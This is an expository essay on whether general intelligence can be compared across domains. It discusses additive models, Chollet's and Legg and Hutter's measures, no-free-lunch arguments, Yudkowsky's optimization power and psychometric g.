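# Can General Intelligence Be Compared Across Domains? Skill, Fame, Context and the Ability to Win Anywhere

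## What a win in one domain shows about general ability

A chess champion wins tournaments, a fund manager earns high returns and a celebrity attracts an audience. Can we conclude from these successes that one of them is more intelligent than another? This is a question about general ability, which is whatever improves results in many different domains, including ones new to the performer (the person or AI system being judged). A domain is a family of tasks with shared rules and knowledge, such as chess or stock picking. Psychologists have worked on comparing people's general ability since the early 1900s. AI researchers now face the same problem with systems that get the top score on one benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) and may or may not be good at anything else.

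A win is hard to attribute to general ability because domain skill, context and luck also contribute. Domain skill is knowledge and practised procedure that helps in only one domain. A memorised chess opening, for example, doesn't help someone manage a share portfolio. Context is anything around the performer that affects the result, such as an employer, an audience, a reputation, opponents, money or tools. Luck is the part of the result that would change if the same performer tried the same thing again in the same surroundings.

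When Magnus Carlsen was 19 and already the world's top-ranked chess player, Grossekathöfer (2010), in *Magnus Carlsen on his chess career*, asked him for his IQ and suggested that he must be incredibly clever. Carlsen said he didn't know his IQ and called himself "a totally normal guy". He attributed his success mainly to the chance to learn more, more quickly. Soviet players had once had a huge advantage because of Moscow's card-index archives, but by 2010 anyone could buy 4.5 million games on a disk for 150 euros, and Carlsen had started using a computer at eleven or twelve. He also stressed pattern recognition, which he had built up over about a thousand serious games. He was therefore explaining his success by context and domain skill. A champion's modesty is weak evidence for that explanation, but his tournament record alone could not show that it was wrong.

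### An additive model

A simple model puts the parts in one line:

**result = loading × general ability + domain skill + context + luck**

A domain's loading measures how strongly its results depend on general ability. A lottery, for example, has a loading of zero. The loading is the same for everyone who takes part in the domain.

Suppose two performers, P and Q, compete with context and luck set to zero. P has general ability 1 and chess skill 3. Q has general ability 2 but has never studied chess, so Q's chess skill is 0. If chess has a loading of 0.5, P scores 0.5 × 1 + 3 = 3.5 and Q scores 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1, so P wins. In a new domain with a loading of 0.8, where neither has any prior skill, P scores 0.8 and Q scores 1.6, so Q wins although neither performer has changed.

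Nobody could have predicted the reversal from the chess scores, because different combinations of general ability, chess skill and circumstances can produce the same score. General ability 1 and chess skill 3 produce P's 3.5, but so would general ability 7 with no chess skill, or general ability 1, chess skill 1 and two points from good coaching and weak opponents.

The chess result is still some evidence of general ability. Q could match P with a chess skill of 2.5, half a point less than P's, because Q has greater general ability. So among players with the same training, the same surroundings and enough games to even out the luck, the better score points to the player with greater general ability. But the chess champion and the fund manager have had very different training, and their scores are in different units.

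The model is a simplification, and its weakest assumption is that the factors add. In people, general ability helps to build domain skill. If skill equals general ability multiplied by years of study, P needed three years to reach a chess skill of 3, and Q would need a year and a half. Context can also multiply the effect of ability. A good research department may help an able fund manager more than a weak one, and then there is no unique way to divide the result between the manager and the firm.

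Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a chess win shows more about a person than about a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to many other things. A program's developers can instead write in the chess knowledge by hand or supply unlimited training data, giving the program as much skill as they like without any ability to generalize. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its builders had learned how to make a chess machine, but neither the machine nor that knowledge carried over to anything except similar board games. Chollet attributes the intelligence in such cases to the engineers.

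The argument is convincing about Deep Blue. For people, it supports only the conclusion that the champion had enough general ability to learn chess very well. Judging how much ability that took, and whether it exceeds the fund manager's, requires knowing how many years the champion studied and how much coaching they had.

### Four ways to pull the parts apart

**Repeating the task** reduces the effect of luck, which differs from one attempt to the next and so tends to cancel out in an average. Suppose that luck in the new domain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 points per contest. Q's true advantage over P is 0.8 points, so Q outscores P in a single contest about 61% of the time. If each of them plays 100 independent contests, Q has the higher average more than 99% of the time. Repetition alone does not average out the effect of context,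 since a manager who spends ten years at one firm repeats the task in the same context. The attempts are also not always independent, because a lucky first success can bring a reputation that helps with the next one.

Evaluators can compare the effects of different surroundings by moving a performer to a new employer, audience or set of opponents within the same domain. If results fall by two points, and stay there over enough attempts to rule out luck, the old surroundings contributed two points more than the new ones. The comparison can't show how much either contributed in total, because nobody performs without surroundings. People also choose when to move, and someone who leaves after an unusually lucky year will probably do worse anywhere. Evaluators can avoid this problem by assigning surroundings at random, which is hard with people but fairly easy with AI systems, because they can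 run the same model in several harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act).

Testing a performer in other domains can help separate general ability from domain-specific skill. Chess skill doesn't help in a domain that shares no knowledge with chess, so an advantage that persists across many unrelated domains may reflect general ability. One formal proposal extends this test to all environments and scores an agent over them. The test can mislead if the domains are more closely related than they look, because the same skill then produces the advantage in all of them. It can also mislead if the performer's context carries over to the new domain. A celebrity who opens a restaurant brings an existing audience, so a full dining room is poor evidence of a talent for running restaurants.

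The evaluator gives every performer a task that none of them has seen before, with the same instructions, examples, practice time and tools, and records how well or how quickly each one learns it. This isolates general learning ability, the part of general ability that turns experience into new skill.

The idea behind the equal budget is that results should count for more when they cost less. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it as a division in 2008. On the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is optimization power (roughly, how strongly a system can push outcomes towards its goals) divided by the resources it needs, or by the amount of optimization that earlier designers had already put into it. Chollet has a more detailed formula of the same family. Schematically, each task contributes

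$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

where priors are the knowledge a learner starts with and generalization stands for how far the task departs from what the learner and its developers had prepared for. He then averages over a stated range of tasks and weights each one by its value.

The ratio alone can mislead. A learner that reaches level 2 in one hour has a ratio of 2, and one that reaches level 10 in ten hours has a ratio of 1, but the first learner might never reach level 10. Chollet therefore proposes comparing learners that start with similar knowledge, on a range of tasks they can all learn, at a fixed level of skill they can all reach. Under those conditions, the most intelligent learner is the one that needs the least experience to reach that level.

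It is hard to ensure that a person and a language model start with similar knowledge, because the person brings decades of life to any new puzzle and the model brings an enormous quantity of text. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a still stricter view, held by some researchers, that a fair comparison requires equal prior knowledge and equal hardware, including computing power. No comparison between a human and a machine is likely to meet that standard. Chollet's less strict approach is to use tasks that require only knowledge close to what humans have innately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that if designers build such a benchmark around one class of abstract puzzle, it may measure a knack for that class rather than general ability. The obvious remedy is to use many kinds of new task, but this is expensive.

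### Correlation and the general factor

When many performers take many tests, researchers can estimate loadings from the data instead of assuming them. Their basic tool is the correlation, *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means the scores have no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation.

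The positive manifold is the finding that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively with one another. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to do better at arithmetic and pattern puzzles. This pattern holds across a group, but there are many individual exceptions.

The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for what all those scores share. A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on *g*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, and the scores are in standard units, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings. For the two domains in which P and Q competed, that is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In practice, researchers start with a table of correlations and work out the loadings that would produce it.

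The general factor need not be a single quantity in the head, since several separate abilities that overlap from test to test could produce the same correlations. The factor also depends on who took the tests and which tests they took. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. Scores for sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would presumably correlate, and one could extract a general fitness factor from them, but even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Human intelligence tests likewise contain only tasks that humans can do. A general factor in human scores is a good reason to expect a person who does well on some of those tests to do well on others, but it is a much poorer guide to how a machine with the same score will do on other tasks.

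### Narrow groups and distant domains

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers study only a narrow, selected group. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* illustrates this with patients' body mass index and waist size. As the patients become more alike in body mass index, it predicts less of the variation in their waist size, even though the underlying line relating the two measures does not change. If all the patients had the same body mass index, the correlation would be zero.

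Champions are among the most heavily selected groups. If a study of elite chess players found no correlation between general ability and results, general ability might still have strongly affected who became elite. Selecting players by results also creates a trade-off between general ability and other sources of success. Among players who all score exactly 3.5 in the model above, those with general ability 1 must get 3 points from other sources, while those with general ability 3 get only 2, so the players with more general ability will look less skilled. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it let in.

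Statisticians can correct for the narrowing if they know how spread out the scores are in the full population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* gives an example in which the sample has half the population's standard deviation, so the correlation is doubled. But statisticians must also decide who the full population is. For a job, it is everyone who applied. Researchers have seldom tested that group, so they have to guess the spread of its scores, and guessing too high inflates the corrected correlation.

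Far transfer is improvement in one domain that carries over to a very different one. *Cognitive Training* contrasts far transfer, such as studying algebra to get better at Chinese, with near transfer, such as algebra helping with geometry. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* counts a gain in mathematics from chess lessons as far transfer.

Far transfer occurs when training in one domain causes a gain in another. People easily confuse it with the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. Chess players could be better than average at mathematics without chess having taught them any, if general ability helps with both and makes able children more likely to take up chess. In the additive model, practice that adds only to domain skill produces no far transfer.

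### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number computed from wins and losses that predicts the result between two opponents. If A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) sets out the same formula for contests between language models.

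Under the regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player's rating changes after a game by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a factor K. K is 10 for players who have reached 2400, so such a player gains 5 points for beating an equally rated opponent.

Elo ratings reduce the effect of luck because they pool many games. But they don't separate general ability, domain skill and any lasting context, since all of these help to win games. Ratings from separate groups of players also can't be compared. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would change no prediction, and FIDE describes its scale as "an arbitrary one". A chess player rated 2800 and a language model rated 1400 on some leaderboard have no common opponents, so the 1400-point gap between them has no meaning.

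## Scoring an agent over all environments

The most literal way to measure general ability is to put a performer into every possible environment and add up the results. In formal theory, an environment is anything that takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a maze, a chess game and a stock market all qualify. An agent is anything that picks actions in response, whether it is a program, an animal or a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote that as an equation:

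$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V is how well the agent does in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to μ. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its performance times the weight over all environments in E. Legg and Hutter call this score the agent's universal intelligence.

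### Performance and weight

V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, so its V is 0.5. An agent that always guesses "none" has a V of 0.25, and one that guesses at random has a V of about 0.33. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can find a better guess. V then depends partly on how fast the agent learns, because less reward remains after each round.

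The cap on total reward replaces the more common discount factor, which shrinks a reward by a fixed percentage for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Choosing the factor therefore means choosing how far-sighted an intelligent agent should be, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't require that choice.

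K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce them. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 512 times as much as one with a 19-bit program.

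Some environments have to count more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so their designers assume that simple patterns are more likely. An agent that makes the same assumption will do well on average under Legg and Hutter's weights.

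An intelligent agent will not always do well. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, and the player keeps the note after every "Yes". By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but the questioner will shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Averaging over many environments keeps this sort of luck from deciding the score.

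Deep Blue scores very low. It does well only at chess, which carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. If that program were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ to the total. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might score higher.

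Like chess, managing a fund and holding an audience are far too complex to carry much weight on their own. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The 100-bit figure is best read as an illustration, but there must be some cut-off because the weights have a finite sum. Some finite list of environments therefore carries 99.9% of the total weight, and the infinitely many others account for the rest.

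### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). On a machine with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that only three environments exist:

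| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Length and weight on machine 1 | Length and weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit, 1/2 | 1 bit, 1/2 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525 and B scores 0.55, so B is the more intelligent agent. On machine 2, describing Y takes one more bit, which halves Y's weight and puts A ahead by 0.50 to 0.45, even though both agents perform exactly as before. A is 0.4 ahead in X, while B is 0.6 ahead in both Y and Z, so B wins only if Y and Z together weigh more than two-thirds as much as X.

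Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine matters. Their main defence is that changing the machine can alter K only by a limited amount. Any universal machine can imitate another by running a translator program, so K rises by at most the translator's length, whatever the environment. They expect translators between reasonable machines to be short, and they suggest allowing only simple reference machines. They also expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and report that natural choices of machine hardly affected the ranking of their simple example agents. But they admit that nobody had found an elegant solution.

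The limit on K gives the ranking only limited protection, because the weights depend exponentially on K. A 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and in the table a single bit was enough to change the winner.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. It studies AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Υ on a given reference machine. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a different reference machine that puts, say, 99.9% of the weight on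 this environment. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, some environment brings both to the point where their actions first differ and then rewards only the first agent's choice, and another environment rewards only the second's. An evaluator therefore cannot avoid the weights by ranking one agent above another only when it meets this standard, and no agent can beat every rival in every environment.

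These proofs use rigged machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, and don't show that two ordinary machines would rank most pairs of agents differently. On an ordinary machine, a program that rewards going left is about as long as one that rewards going right, so the effects of many arbitrary environments on an agent's score should roughly cancel out. But nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

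Comparing two agents by Υ is therefore most believable when one does better in most simple environments on any machine people would think of using. It is least believable when each agent is strong where the other is weak, as is likely with a chess champion and a fund manager.

No program can compute K, which is also a practical obstacle. To know that a program is the shortest, an evaluator has to rule out every shorter one, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they see Υ as a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating it by generating random programs as environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length.

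Legg and Hutter also suggest replacing K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already built such a test, the C-Test, from letter sequences of known complexity. One item of complexity 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the next letter is g because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter find the results intuitively reasonable. They object that it only tests prediction, whereas an agent in the world also has to act.

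### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that universal intelligence is impossible for a deeper reason. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied algorithms that search for good points in an unknown landscape. There is a finite set of points, a finite set of possible values, and a function f that gives each point its value. An algorithm looks up one new point at a time and may use the values it has already seen to decide where to look next. After m look-ups it has a list of values, d. Their first theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

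$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible function. If all functions count equally, each list of values is as likely under one algorithm as under the other. So whatever method one uses to score the lists, both algorithms have the same average. That includes an algorithm that searches at random.

If each of three boxes either contains a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes. Ann opens box 1, then opens box 2 if she found a coin and box 3 if she didn't. Ben also starts with box 1 but then does the opposite. Over the eight arrangements, each of them finds two coins twice, one coin four times and nothing twice, for an average of one coin. Ann's rule gives her no advantage because, whatever box 1 held, the next box she opens contains a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

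Now suppose that only two of the arrangements ever occur, with equal probability. Either boxes 1 and 2 hold coins and box 3 is empty, or only box 3 holds a coin. Ann now averages 1.5 coins and Ben 0.5, because the contents of box 1 now show what is in the other boxes, and Ann's rule happens to use that information correctly.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a tie over a limited set of functions. All the functions in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the values among the points must always produce another function in the set. The pair of arrangements above fails this condition because moving the coin from box 2 to box 3 gives an arrangement that never occurs. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either.

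Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ because they don't weight all environments equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) supports them with a proof that some search algorithms beat others when simpler functions count for more in this way.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) finds replies of this kind unconvincing. He uses equal weighting only as a mathematical tool and never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He argues that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Weighting problems by simplicity assumes a particular mix of problems, and it is no surprise that some algorithms suit that mix better than others.

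The two positions are compatible. The theorem doesn't make Υ impossible, but it means that only the weights separate good agents from bad ones. An evaluator therefore has to defend the weights to defend the ranking, which is the same difficulty that the choice of reference machine raised.

People usually choose the method that has predicted best on data kept aside for testing. In Wolpert's most striking example, choosing the method that predicted worst works just as well over all possible problems. Similarly, an evaluator who expects someone with good results in ten domains to do well in an eleventh assumes that the eleventh resembles the ten in some relevant way. Almost everybody would make that assumption, and it is probably right, but no theorem guarantees it.

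### Is human intelligence general?

This question became a public dispute in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that humans only seem general to themselves. As evidence, he said that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible sequences of moves.

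Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that their architecture could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that humans had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

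In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author write that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Computers play far better, and a program that beats him is no longer hard to write. If even the best chess player in history is poor at chess, they argue, then humans can adapt well only to the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for.

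A person can be worse than a machine at chess and still be much more general, because generality concerns how many things a performer can do. The facts about Carlsen show that human chess has a low ceiling compared with what is possible, but losing to a specialist in one domain is little evidence of how general a player is. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had rebuilt it.

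The evolutionary part of the argument is weaker still. Chess didn't matter for human survival, yet people learn it well enough to beat any beginner easily. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that even these players are poor by a computer's standards. That would make the claim very hard to refute, because any skill counts as poor once a machine does better.

Hassabis's remark about inventing chess has some force, since people have invented many things that hunter-gatherers never needed. But chess is biased evidence because people invent games that people can play, and no game that requires holding a million positions in mind has become popular. Inventions such as the jumbo jet, another of his examples, are also the work of many people over generations, so they are better evidence of what societies can do than of what a single brain can do.

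His argument from computability is too broad. It would also count a cheap laptop with unlimited memory as extremely intelligent, because the laptop could run any program. Learning requires finding a program, not just being able to run it. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

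But that reply also proves too much. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ rules that give a yes or no answer to every string of 100 binary digits, and almost none of them can be described much more briefly than by listing every answer. No physical machine could store more than a vanishingly small fraction of these lists. By this count, every possible system is extremely narrow, and a person is hardly more general than a thermostat. The count is unhelpful because it treats all functions as equally important, including the vast majority that nobody has any reason to compute.

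Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem and on an argument about energy. They say that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task shrinks towards zero, so a specialist will win. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's definition sets an infeasible goal. The energy argument has two problems. First, a system can give half its energy to one task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after and so on. Every task then gets some energy, and the split resembles what Legg and Hutter's weights encourage. Second, the same learning can serve many tasks, so someone who learns arithmetic doesn't have to learn it again for each new trade.

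Besides, a scale like Υ can be useful even if no agent reaches the top. Goldfeder and colleagues also raise a much stronger objection, that nobody can compute Υ.

Their own proposal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which describes a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. This goal is more practical than success in all computable environments, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important, and that is another way of choosing weights. The proposal also describes a target for AI systems and doesn't include a rule for ranking performers that fall short of it. If one person learns chess faster and another learns accounting faster, we can't rank them overall until we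 decide how much each skill counts.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks and resources to assume. Hassabis can call a brain general if it has unlimited time and memory, while LeCun and his co-authors can call it specialised if it has human limits and the tasks include every possible function. Neither setting is much use for comparing actual performers. Comparing how two of them do on a stated range of tasks with the same limited resources is more informative.

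### Optimization per unit of resources

In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" is there because he divides optimization power by the resources used. "Cross-domain" excludes systems that can reach their goals in only one kind of situation, such as a chess program.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, a post in the same series, explains how to calculate the numerator. The method ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and counts how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If 8 of 1,024 possible outcomes meet that standard, the agent's result is in the top 1/128. Halving the possibilities seven times leaves 1/128 of them, so this is 7 bits of optimization.

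Yudkowsky divides by resources because otherwise brute effort would count as intelligence. Natural selection has produced extremely improbable outcomes, such as eyes and wings, but he regards it as stupid by human standards because it needed vast numbers of organisms and generations to do so. He once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which Yudkowsky instead treats as resources to divide by.

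Legg and Hutter disagree. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, nobody would call it *more* intelligent because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning how much intelligence a system delivers for the computing power it uses, as a separate and valuable property. The rat example is persuasive about how people ordinarily use the word "intelligent". It matters less to an employer or AI developer who has to pay for the resources, and who can report performance and cost separately.

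Bits also don't translate well between domains, so ten bits of optimization in chess and ten bits in the stock market need not reflect the same ability. Only two strings of ten million binary digits have no two neighbours the same. Writing one of them counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a program of a few lines can do it. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so writing one counts as fewer bits, yet most people would find it much harder. Yudkowsky's answer was that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that a blind search would find it harder. That is true, but it means the number of bits measures how small the target is, not how much intelligence it takes to hit it.

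Readers of the original posts also objected that wealth and power, like intelligence, help people reach improbable goals. Suppose someone who isn't clever learns the password to a huge forgotten bank account. They can bring about many outcomes that Einstein could not, so measured by optimization power alone, they would be more intelligent than Einstein. A brilliant program on a sealed computer, with no way to affect anything outside, would score zero.

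Dividing by resources helps correct for differences in wealth. If two people achieve the same 10-bit result, but one spends $10,000 and the other spends $10 million, their ratios differ by a factor of a thousand. The ratio should use the money spent on the task rather than the money owned, because otherwise an inheritance would lower a person's measured intelligence. The ratio can still mislead, as it can with hours of practice. If the first $10,000 buys most of the improvement that money can buy, the person who spends $10 million will have a much lower ratio even if both are equally able.

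Power is harder to divide out, because people often keep it after using it. A head of government can give an order and still hold office the next day, and *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* attributes such influence more to authority and trust than to individual brilliance. A comment on *Economic definition of intelligence*, Yudkowsky's follow-up post, proposes that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal leaves less for another. By that test, authority that an order does not use up would be left out of the denominator, and everything the office made possible would be counted as the office-holder's intelligence. An evaluator could try to assign authority a value, but would then need to know how much of the result was due to the office, which the measure was supposed to show.

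Legg and Hutter's framework handles this better because every agent in a given environment has the same possible actions and starts from the same position, so no agent brings money, an audience or a title. An evaluator can copy that part of their method without computing K or choosing a reference machine, by giving all performers the same budget and tools on a published list of tasks. The list still reflects somebody's choice of weights, but others can see it, change it and check whether the ranking holds.

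## Mental tests, jobs and racetrack betting

The main evidence that people can be compared across domains is the positive manifold, which the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904, based partly on the marks of pupils at a preparatory school. Pupils who were good at Classics were usually also good at French, English, mathematics and even music.

Spearman argued that a single general factor could explain the pattern, and his figures allow a rough check. Classics and English correlated at 0.78, Classics and music at 0.63, and English and music at 0.51. If each correlation is the product of the two subjects' loadings on that factor, the loadings must be about 0.98 for Classics, 0.79 for English and 0.64 for music. Almost any three positive correlations can be fitted this way, so a real test needs a fourth subject. French correlated at 0.83 with Classics, which gives it a loading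 of 0.85 and predicts correlations of 0.67 with English and 0.54 with music. Spearman reported 0.67 and 0.57.

### Three levels of ability

A single factor fits less well when some of the tests are very similar. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict, so they must have something else in common. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), the American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets from decades of research to work out how clusters of similar tests fit together. He arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or memory for digits. Tests of related narrow abilities correlate, which gives a middle level of about eight broad abilities. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, which puts a general factor at the top.

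Later researchers merged this scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which many designers of intelligence tests now use. Cattell had distinguished fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) from crystallized ability (knowledge and skill built up through learning). The merged model includes both as broad abilities, along with others such as visual processing, memory and speed. Although the model includes Horn's name, he never accepted the general factor, *g*. He thought the broad abilities were real and *g* was only an average of whatever tests a researcher had chosen.

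In a varied set of tests, the general factor (*g*) typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. That corresponds to a typical loading of about 0.67, since the square of 0.67 is 0.45. Someone one standard deviation above average in *g* will score above average on most tests, but has about an 18% chance of scoring below average on any particular one. So *g* is reasonable for comparing two people across many mental tasks, but fairly poor for predicting who will win at one of them.

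### What produces the general factor

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Humphreys (1986), in *Commentary*, complained that most psychologists after Spearman had also treated *g* as an entity without justification. Humphreys (1994) made a similar complaint about Carroll, who wanted his factors to be real capacities of the mind. Humphreys asked for specific theories that researchers could test against one another.

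One candidate is the mutualism model, which the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006. In this model abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary understands more explanations and so reasons better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more new words. With only two abilities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, growth in the model stops when

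$$x_1 = K_1 + c\,x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_2 = K_2 + c\,x_1$$

where *K* is the level each ability would reach alone and *c* is the strength of the help. Suppose that *c* is 0.2 and a child's limits are 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning. The child ends up with about 11.7 and 8.3, so the weaker ability has gained more from the stronger one than it gave back. If the limits vary equally and independently from child to child, the final abilities correlate at 2*c*/(1 + *c*²), which is 0.38. Tests of the two abilities would therefore show a positive manifold, although no common cause was there at the start.

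Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a different explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argue that every test item draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to words or to shapes, while others, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed for nearly every kind of item. Scores correlate because the tests use some of the same processes. If two tests each depended on ten independent and equally important processes and shared four of them, their scores would correlate at 0.4. Kovacs and Conway add that the shared processes can act as a bottleneck, so that a person who keeps losing track of a puzzle will fail it however many words they know.

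Some evidence supports the overlap. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, report that measures of intelligence, working memory, attention and processing speed correlate positively, sometimes at close to 1 after a correction for measurement error. But they note that genes, shared strategies or connections between brain regions could all explain this. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, because each could produce the same correlations.

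The explanations differ in what they imply for training. If abilities help one another to grow, improving a child's vocabulary should eventually improve their reasoning, but under the overlap theory it should help only with test items that use words. The choice of explanation matters less for ranking people, because a test score can predict success in many domains even if it summarises a dozen separate processes.

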